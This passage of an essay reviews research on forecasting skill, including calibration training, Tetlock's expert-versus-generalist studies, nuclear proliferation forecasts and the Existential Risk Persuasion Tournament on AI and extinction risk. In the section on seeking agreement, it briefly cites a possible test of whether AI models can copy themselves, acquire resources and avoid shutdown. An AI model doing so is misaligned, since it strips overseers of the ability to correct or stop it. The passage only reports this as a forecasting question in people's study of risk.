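But for a calibrated person, whose 90% claims are true 90% of the time, the same change doubles the expected score, from 0.09 to 0.18. People who move to a new subject usually don't know which case they are in. Stone and Opel describe a well-known pattern in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A correction learned on hard trivia may therefore be wrong for easier questions about a person's own budget.

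Becoming less certain can make estimates of catastrophe worse. In these experiments, being less certain means moving towards 50%. That would have improved low estimates in Friedman's survey too, because statements that officials rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. But a researcher who applied the same correction to a 1% chance of some disaster would raise it to perhaps 10% or 20%, and would then be predicting disasters far more often than before. The correction suits surveys in which many unlikely-sounding statements are true, whereas most disasters that people imagine for a given year don't happen.

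Extra doubt about a donor would often be useful. A director whose confidence that next year's grant will arrive drops from 98% to 85% has a much stronger reason to build up reserves. But a director who is equally doubtful about every donor still can't tell which ones to investigate. That takes discrimination, which improved in Stone and Opel's experiment only when students learned about the subject itself.

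### Teaching general rules

Other psychologists tried to teach people rules of reasoning and had more success. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people that a large random sample is likely to resemble its population more closely than a small one does (the law of large numbers). Some participants read a four-page explanation that used red and blue gumballs in an urn. Others saw the law applied to three examples about things that people can measure objectively, such as sports results.

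Participants then wrote answers to everyday problems. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes a day, winning on the right-hand one and losing on the left. An old man who has played both for years tells him the right-hand machine is the bad one. Keith decides the old man is wrong. A good answer points out that Keith has seen far fewer plays than the old man. Other problems concerned personal judgments, such as which of two colleges a student would like better.

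Both kinds of training led people to use statistical reasoning more often and better. People who had seen only objective examples improved just as much on the other kinds of problem, whereas a strict domain-specific view would predict improvement only on problems like the examples. The improvement extended to personal judgments, such as deciding after one pleasant dinner that a donor is honest. The law of large numbers applies to these judgments as much as to gumballs, but people rarely think of statistics when making them. In earlier research by the same group, only about a quarter of answers to such problems used any statistical idea.

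However, the trained participants' test booklet said that the law of large numbers might be useful for many of the problems, while the control group's booklet did not. A similar hint helped many of Gick and Holyoak's participants. The trained participants in the first experiment therefore didn't have to recognize on their own that the rule applied. To address this, Fong and colleagues later tested people completely outside the context of their statistics training, and the results suggest that the benefit can survive in that setting.

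Truong (2022) also found transfer without an obvious hint. After reading a description of a politically active woman, people often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Teaching with Venn diagrams, in which one circle lies inside another, helped people avoid this kind of mistake on new problems, even when Truong disguised the purpose of the lesson. The new problems had the same logical structure as the old ones, so this is fairly near transfer.

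Longer education may have broader effects. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found that training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning about everyday events. Students in those two subjects constantly have to draw conclusions from variable evidence about people. A catastrophe researcher's earlier training may therefore matter as much to their practical risk judgment as their study of catastrophes.

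Unlike the calibration experiments, none of these tests had real outcomes against which to check participants' conclusions. Fong and colleagues gave top marks to answers that correctly used a statistical idea. The form of the trained participants' reasoning was better, as it was for Schraagen's experienced researchers, but this doesn't establish that they would have judged a real slot machine or college more accurately.

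### An unannounced business case

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, studied something closer to a practical decision. They wanted to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks and neglect evidence against it. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had already found that a single training session had medium to large effects on several biases in two experiments that followed people over time. It was unclear whether the effect would last outside the laboratory, where nothing reminds people of the training.

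The participants were 290 graduate students in three professional programmes who played a training game once. As part of their studies, they also solved a business case about whether a team should enter a race. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned about the cold. The students didn't know the case was related to the training. Their timetables determined whether they played the game before or after solving the case, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

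Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the worse option, which was to race. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* puts the difference at 19%, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* gives 29%. The effect was as strong among students who had trained at least 43 days earlier as among those who had trained 11 days earlier. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing, which suggests that they weighed the evidence more evenly.

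This is the best evidence here for the training claim, since the students had to notice for themselves that the lesson applied. But it is only one case, written by somebody else and containing the bias that the game taught people to avoid. The better choice was also the cautious one, and the trained students were less confident in their decision than the others. A general shift towards caution might therefore explain part of the result, as it explained much of the improvement among analysts and officials. Testing this would require a second case in which the students' first impression is again misleading but the right choice is to go ahead.

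### What a trained researcher could bring to the donor decision

The successes with rules are compatible with the disappointing results for calibration. The rule that small samples mislead applies to donors as well as gumballs, so a person who remembers it at the right moment can use it. Calibration, however, depends on how much a person knows about the particular subject. Knowing exactly how ignorant one is about rivers and capitals gives little guidance about how well one understands a donor's accounts.

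A catastrophe researcher with good training in probability is therefore somewhat more likely than an untrained colleague to ask how many cases a judgment rests on and to look for evidence against it. There is much less reason to expect that 80% of the donors the researcher rates as 80% likely to be safe will turn out to be safe. The petroleum students were given no prompt to consider base rates or contrary evidence. If a large part of the problem is that people don't recognize when their training applies, a charity can get more from such a researcher by asking directly, before each large grant, what the base rate of failure is and what would show that the donor is unsound.

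None of these experiments trained people in catastrophe forecasting, which probably has weaker effects than calibration training. Catastrophe forecasters lack the prompt feedback that the trainees got on dozens or thousands of answers, and even the trainees' improved calibration carried over only in part. However, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) points out that earlier training research relied heavily on poorly motivated students, single sessions and very short lessons. Motivated people who practise for months on real questions, as the Good Judgment Project's volunteers could with world politics, may learn something that lasts longer and applies more widely.

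## Experts against generalists in political forecasting

If people can be calibrated only about subjects they know well, specialists should forecast their own subject better than outsiders. Tetlock tested this in politics for about twenty years before the Good Judgment Project began. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that specialists forecast hardly any better inside their own area than outside it. He and three colleagues later found a clear exception. Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, even 25 years ahead.

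### Tetlock's twenty-year study

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

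Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's economy growing by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes to show how likely they thought each was. By 2003 Tetlock had 82,361 forecasts. Other accounts, including his own, give the total as 28,000 or 29,000, probably because they count each answer once instead of counting its three probabilities separately. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450.

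Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination, both inside and outside their specialties, and compared them with several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | How the average expert did against it |
|---|---|
| Giving each of the three outcomes the same probability | Slightly better |
| Experts from other specialties | About the same |
| Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley | Much better |
| A simple rule that predicts more of the same | Slightly worse |
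| Formal statistical models | Much worse |

The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

Tetlock called the people who forecast outside their specialty "dilettantes", which has misled many readers. As Gavin Leech notes in a comment under Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), they were experts with doctorates in neighbouring areas. Tetlock's study compared, for example, a scholar of Canada with a scholar of Nigeria when both forecast Canadian politics. It compared scholars with amateurs only in the part with undergraduates, who did even worse than if they had assigned equal probabilities to every outcome.

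These results could mean that the scholar of Nigeria carried a general skill over to Canada, or that detailed knowledge of Canada was of little use on these questions. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner favour the second explanation in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). They think knowledge helps up to about the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine, and a doctorate or professorship adds almost nothing beyond that. The students were presumably below that level.

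### The chimpanzee

The book became famous for the claim that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, which Tetlock and his co-authors later said the study did not show. Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt experts' warnings about leaving. Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. But he had encouraged the comparison himself in his essay with Gardner, which put the average expert only a little ahead of the chimpanzee.

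The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out "dumb questions", which experts would have answered correctly and random guessers would often have got wrong. He also gave the guessers three sensible ranges to choose from, so they could never predict that an economy would grow a millionfold. This is a good objection to comparing experts with chance, but it doesn't explain why experts lost to a rule that predicts more of the same, which anyone can apply without knowing anything about the country.

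The experts also had little reason to try hard. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that Tetlock had promised them anonymity and that the study had no public winners or losers. The results show how well experts forecast when they answer a long survey as a favour. They might do better on a question that affects their own work, or worse if they have a stake in the answer.

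### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some of the experts did have foresight. They differed from the others in their style of thinking, not in their politics, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock calls the two types foxes and hedgehogs, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he describes foxes as people who know many little things, draw on several traditions and accept ambiguity. Hedgehogs know one big thing, work within one tradition and apply its formulas to untidy problems. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. They beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rule, whereas hedgehogs lost to both.

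Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock asked experts how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. From these answers, Bayes' rule gives how much they should change their minds after the event. Collins reports that foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. If someone should have dropped from 80% confidence in a theory to 50%, a typical fox would stop at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%.

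Expertise may have made hedgehogs worse forecasters. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, hedgehogs did notably badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to find support for whatever they already believed. A researcher who has spent ten years on one catastrophic danger could easily develop this habit, although many catastrophe researchers draw on several fields and would count as foxes.

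One defence of hedgehogs is particularly relevant to catastrophe research. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock accept that when something very surprising happens, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether the correct predictions justify them depends on one's values. A government might gladly accept many false warnings of a pandemic to get one true one. Some hedgehogs said they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to give them credit for this, and they still did worse.

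Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the chances of detailed scenarios, because they were good at imagining how each one could come true. Tetlock asked experts for the chance that Canada would break up, then split the possibilities into scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes. After foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 100%, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. This mistake matters in catastrophe research, where writing scenarios is a large part of the work. A director who lists a dozen ways to lose a donor can make the same mistake, but can catch it by adding up the probabilities.

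### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

At an Edge master class in 2015, Tetlock said that hardly anyone could beat simple extrapolation, or do appreciably better than chance, on political questions five years ahead. Some forecasts from his earlier project looked much further ahead, and by 2022 all the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

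Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would test a nuclear weapon and officially declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. Fifteen of the 47 counted as nuclear specialists because they had spent much of their careers on the subject, and nine of the 1997 group as specialists on borders. The others were highly educated generalists.

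*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentators, reports the average 25-year forecasts shown in the table. They cover India, Pakistan and North Korea, which became declared nuclear powers, and some other countries.

| Country | Became a declared nuclear power? | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
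| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

The specialists were closer to the truth on every country in the table except Iran. The reply summarizes such results with the area under the curve, a measure of discrimination. A government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the real cases and reacted to 4% of the false ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the two rates against each other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went nuclear is higher than one about a country that didn't, counting ties as half.

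The area was 0.98 for specialists and 0.93 for generalists at five years, and 0.97 and 0.89 at 25 years, so the gap widened from 0.05 to 0.08. On borders, the area fell from about 0.86 to 0.75 for both groups, and specialists had no advantage at any horizon.

Nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than generalists did. When specialists put the chance of spread above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that specialists would exaggerate the danger they study, since their careers depend on other people taking it seriously.

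The evidence is thinner than these figures suggest. Only three countries changed status, and the main significance test treats forecasts about the same country at three horizons as separate cases. The researchers acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a poor probability scale and too little time to think. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought an event 3% likely had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. Catastrophe forecasters often work entirely with probabilities between zero and 10%, which this scale could not record. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid.

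Forecasts of nuclear war show how much a peaceful period can make forecasters look better than they are. In 1997 the nuclear specialists on average put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been worse than the generalists', at 0.85 compared with 0.73. With only one outcome to judge by, nobody can tell whether the specialists understood the danger better or were lucky.

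### How yearly risks add up

The same study looked at whether forecasters understood how risk accumulates. If an event has probability f in each period, the chance that it doesn't happen in a given period is 1 − f. If the periods are independent, the chance that it doesn't happen in any of T periods is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T.

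A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war compounds to 63.4% over a century (1 − 0.99^100). People often take shortcuts instead, such as adding up the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or assuming that the risk for the century is about the same as for a year, which gives 1%. By the same formula, a charity with a 10% yearly chance of losing its main donor has a 41% chance of losing that donor within five years.

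Tetlock and colleagues used a formula to calculate, from each person's five-year forecast, what the 10-year and 25-year forecasts should have been. For a five-year forecast of 20%, the formula gives 36% and 67%. The actual forecasts differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average and from simple addition by 10, so people's reasoning was somewhat closer to the formula than to addition. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little.

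The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, and the researchers conclude from this that more accurate forecasters also reasoned more coherently. But their regression found no significant link between being a specialist and following the formula (p = .31). The coarse scale also made some sensible people look incoherent. Someone who saw a 3% chance in five years should have seen about a 14% chance in 25 years, but on this scale they had to answer 0% and then 10%. Those answers don't fit the formula, which gives 0% for every longer period if the five-year answer is 0%.

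The forecasts of nuclear war seem to favour the specialists more strongly. Their average forecast of 5% for ten years compounds to 40% for a century, which matches the forecast they gave. The generalists' 13% compounds to 75%, but they gave 42%. However, this gap may only mean that the generalists disagreed more among themselves. If half of them had said 0% and half 26% for ten years, and all had compounded correctly, their average for the century would have been about 48%.

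One person's uncertainty has the same effect. Suppose a director thinks a donor is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a 20% chance of failing each year. The average yearly risk is 10%, but the five-year risk is half of 67%, or about 34%, rather than the 41% that a constant 10% risk would give. The formula is easy to use, but judging whether the yearly risk is constant and independent from year to year takes knowledge of the donor.

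### The claim about intelligence analysts

The best-known claim in favor of generalists is that the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. Leech and Yagudin looked for the evidence and concluded that the result came from a different comparison. The claim became public in 2013, when the columnist David Ignatius reported leaked results in the *Washington Post*, and Mellers, Baker and colleagues repeated it in 2017.

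The usual source for this comparison is an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and others. It covers 139 questions that analysts had answered in an internal prediction market, where they traded shares that paid out if an event happened, so that the price served as a forecast. On a version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the market scored 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% better. That method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. This last step helps because each forecaster has only part of the available information, so the group can justify more confidence than its average member.

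Goldstein and his co-authors compared about twenty methods and picked this one after seeing how well each had done. The company that grew out of the project confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that none of the comparisons used superforecasters alone. The volunteers' prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 35% therefore probably came from a better way of combining forecasts. Nobody has tested the same method on the analysts' forecasts.

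The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialties. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, points out that an analyst who worked on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Outsiders can't check this because the market's records are mostly secret.

Researchers have also compared the analysts' prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports. The reports rarely give numbers, so five analysts read them and estimated the implied probabilities. Mandel (2019) criticizes this method in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. Readers who were better forecasters extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of .98. The scores may therefore reflect the five readers' skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

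Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared good generalist forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well, and in an unpublished extension the forecasters did about 3% better. So the evidence doesn't show that a good forecaster can replace someone who knows the subject, but it also gives experts little reason to dismiss good forecasters.

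### When specialist knowledge helps

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the three commentators on the 25-year forecasts, suggests why specialists did well on nuclear weapons but not on borders. He thinks expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. It helps less when the causes are obvious enough for everyone to forecast well, or too irregular for anyone to. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a few known pressures can stop it. Borders change in many different ways, so understanding Quebec may not help someone forecast whether Ethiopia's borders will change.

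This account is plausible, but Treisman offered it after the results were known, and it covers only two subjects. It also differs somewhat from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. The nuclear specialists had few past cases and very slow feedback, so they can't have learned their skill through quick correction. They seem to have relied on explicit knowledge of how states acquire weapons and why most don't. If so, a catastrophe researcher may forecast well without much feedback where the mechanism is well understood, as it is for some diseases.

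On a practical question, the same researcher is a generalist. Lacking expertise does little harm when the causes are obvious, as when a charity spends more than it earns every month. It also matters little when the causes are very irregular, as when two founders might fall out, because nobody else forecasts that well either. The researcher is at the greatest disadvantage with a donor who may be insolvent or dishonest, because fraud and insolvency have regular signs that an outsider is unlikely to know.

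On nuclear weapons, the generalists gave probabilities that were too low for the real cases and too high for most of the false ones, apparently because they relied on features anyone could see, such as wealth or hostile neighbours. A researcher who judged donors in the same way might worry about an odd but solvent one and trust a well-presented one who is about to fail. The generalists were also closer to their subject than the researcher would be, since they already worked on other parts of world politics.

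Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might capture most of what the nuclear specialists knew: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. They propose using a tournament from 2024 to 2049 to test whether such a checklist can turn generalists into "instant experts". A charity could try something similar much sooner by asking a fraud investigator which five facts to check before it accepts a large grant.

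## Whether near-term accuracy shows whose catastrophe forecasts to trust

Tetlock and his colleagues had to wait 25 years to learn that specialists had forecast the spread of nuclear weapons well. We can't wait until 2100 to learn who is right about human extinction, but we can check a forecaster's record over the next two or three years. If the people with the best short-term records tended to agree about the rest of the century, that would be a reason to lean towards their view. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was the first large attempt to find out whether they do. So far its organizers have found almost no connection between short-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction, although one group forecast AI progress noticeably better than the other.

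### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the exercise worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online with others of their own type. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again and submitted new forecasts.

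The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. For more distant questions, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. It also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The last two rows use experts on the subject in question.

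| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the relative gaps on extinction are similar, with the experts' figure roughly eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how easily humanity could die out from any cause, which knowledge of AI would not settle.

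Four months of debate changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. However, someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make the same forecasts. The worried participants also overestimated how worried others were about long-run AI risk, which is harder to explain by that expectation.

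Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another said they had never had a productive conversation of this kind in a comment thread. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some had probably chosen their field because they were already worried about extinction, so we can't tell from their estimates how studying the subject would change an open-minded person's views.

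Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This early result seemed to favour the superforecasters' view, but people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so those whose own estimates were low would have guessed well even without special knowledge of extinction.

### A second attempt at agreement

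The institute then brought together 22 people with much more extreme views. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the project in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and by the end could largely explain each other's arguments, but their views barely converged. Poor discussion therefore probably doesn't explain the tournament disagreement either.

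The organizers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' forecasts closer. Participants estimated that the most useful question the organizers found would close only about one point of the 25-point gap. One candidate was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they saw only a 1% chance of it happening, so they expected the question to raise their estimate by an average of about 0.009 percentage points.

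### The first 38 results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions that had known outcomes, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

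Individual participants still did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat trend extrapolation, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule is weak. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Simple rules do well on such questions, but a rule that always predicts no change can never predict a catastrophe.

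The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants held broadly similar views about 2100.

This result rules out a strong connection but not a modest one. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of .15 in either direction. Scores based on 38 questions are also noisy. In the Good Judgment Project, a person's scores on any two questions correlated at only about .04. If the tournament's questions were equally informative, the reliability of a score based on 38 of them would be

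(38 × 0.04) / (1 + 37 × 0.04) ≈ 0.61.

Noise of this size multiplies a correlation by the square root of 0.61, or about 0.78. A true correlation of .2 would then appear as about .16, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Mellers and her colleagues found an average correlation of about that size among their three laboratory measures of judgment, so the tournament could easily have missed a link as large as earlier research would suggest.

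The real limits are probably worse, because the many questions about unlikely events are a poor measure of anyone's skill. The organizers had also selected participants for skill or knowledge, which left little variation among them and made any connection harder to detect.

A clear correlation would also have been hard to interpret. In a quiet period, people who habitually give low probabilities score well on questions about wars and attacks, and they will also give low probabilities of extinction. Short-term accuracy would then go with low extinction forecasts even if these people knew nothing about the long term. When AI advances quickly, people who habitually give high probabilities score well on questions about its progress. The near-zero correlation might partly reflect these two effects cancelling out.

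### Where the experts did better

The groups differed mainly on AI progress. The institute compared the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
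| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

All four results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. Each was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. How strongly this favors the experts depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and an observer who started out undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress would become about 98% confident in the experts' view. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results. If they count as a single surprise with the average ratio of 2.5, the observer's confidence rises only to about 71%.

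The AI experts' advantage may also partly reflect a general expectation of rapid technological change. In climate technology, that expectation made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who expect every technology to advance quickly will be right about the ones that do, even if they have no special insight into them. The climate forecasts came from different experts, so their errors don't cancel the AI experts' better results, but they are a reason not to credit all of those results to insight into AI.

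Earlier forecasts had gone wrong in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests including MATH. The actual MATH score fell at the far upper end of the range they had thought possible.

### Eighteen months of faster progress

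The pattern has continued since the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

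Todd had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members. He forecast that AI systems would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math questions, by the end of 2026. They had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI systems to be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours by the end of 2026. AI systems reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

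People who knew a lot about AI still made very large forecasting errors. In a survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of those problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

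Todd's comparison covers forecasts he chose, including his own, over a single period of unusually fast progress. Company leaders sell AI and would probably have sounded just as optimistic if progress had slowed, so their good record over these 18 months is weak evidence of judgment. They can also see models before release, which may have given them an advantage over other forecasters.

Todd's explanation of some of his own errors fits the research on feedback. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that on some tests a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. Forecasters of AI progress now see results within months, so they can learn from their errors.

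Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over programming and then become far more capable than people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on their own scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. They revised that estimate to about 75% in July. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

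The scenario's errors varied in size and direction. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The overall grade also depends on the method. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, although Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure. Todd estimates the pace at 70% to 90%.

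Although events moved at only three-quarters of the speed the scenario predicted, it was still much more accurate than most forecasts, and its detailed predictions made it easy to check. But its boldest prediction, the step from automated programming to superhuman AI, has not been tested. Accuracy about the pace of early progress is some evidence about when later steps will happen, but little evidence about whether they will end in catastrophe.

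### From AI progress to extinction

A forecast of extinction from AI combines judgments about whether AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity, whether people will lose control of it or misuse it, and whether anyone would survive. AI's scores on mathematics tests are relevant mainly to the first judgment.

In the follow-up study of 22 people, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI systems would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important areas by 2100. If all the risk came from worlds with such systems, the worried group expected AI to be disastrous in about 28% of them (25/88), and the sceptics in about 0.11% (0.1/90). Almost all of the 250-fold disagreement is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives, so a forecaster could correctly predict every AI test result until then and still be badly wrong about the danger.

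Timing matters because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing, compared with 40% for the worried group. The sceptics apparently expected the danger to arrive much later rather than never, so evidence that AI is developing faster than they thought should worry them.

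The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1% if AI matches people at most tasks by 2070, more than four times their estimate without that condition. If recent progress persuaded them that AI will reach that level, then by their own reasoning their estimate would rise to about 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are therefore evidence against the superforecasters' lowest estimates, but they do not show that the experts' estimates of extinction risk are right.

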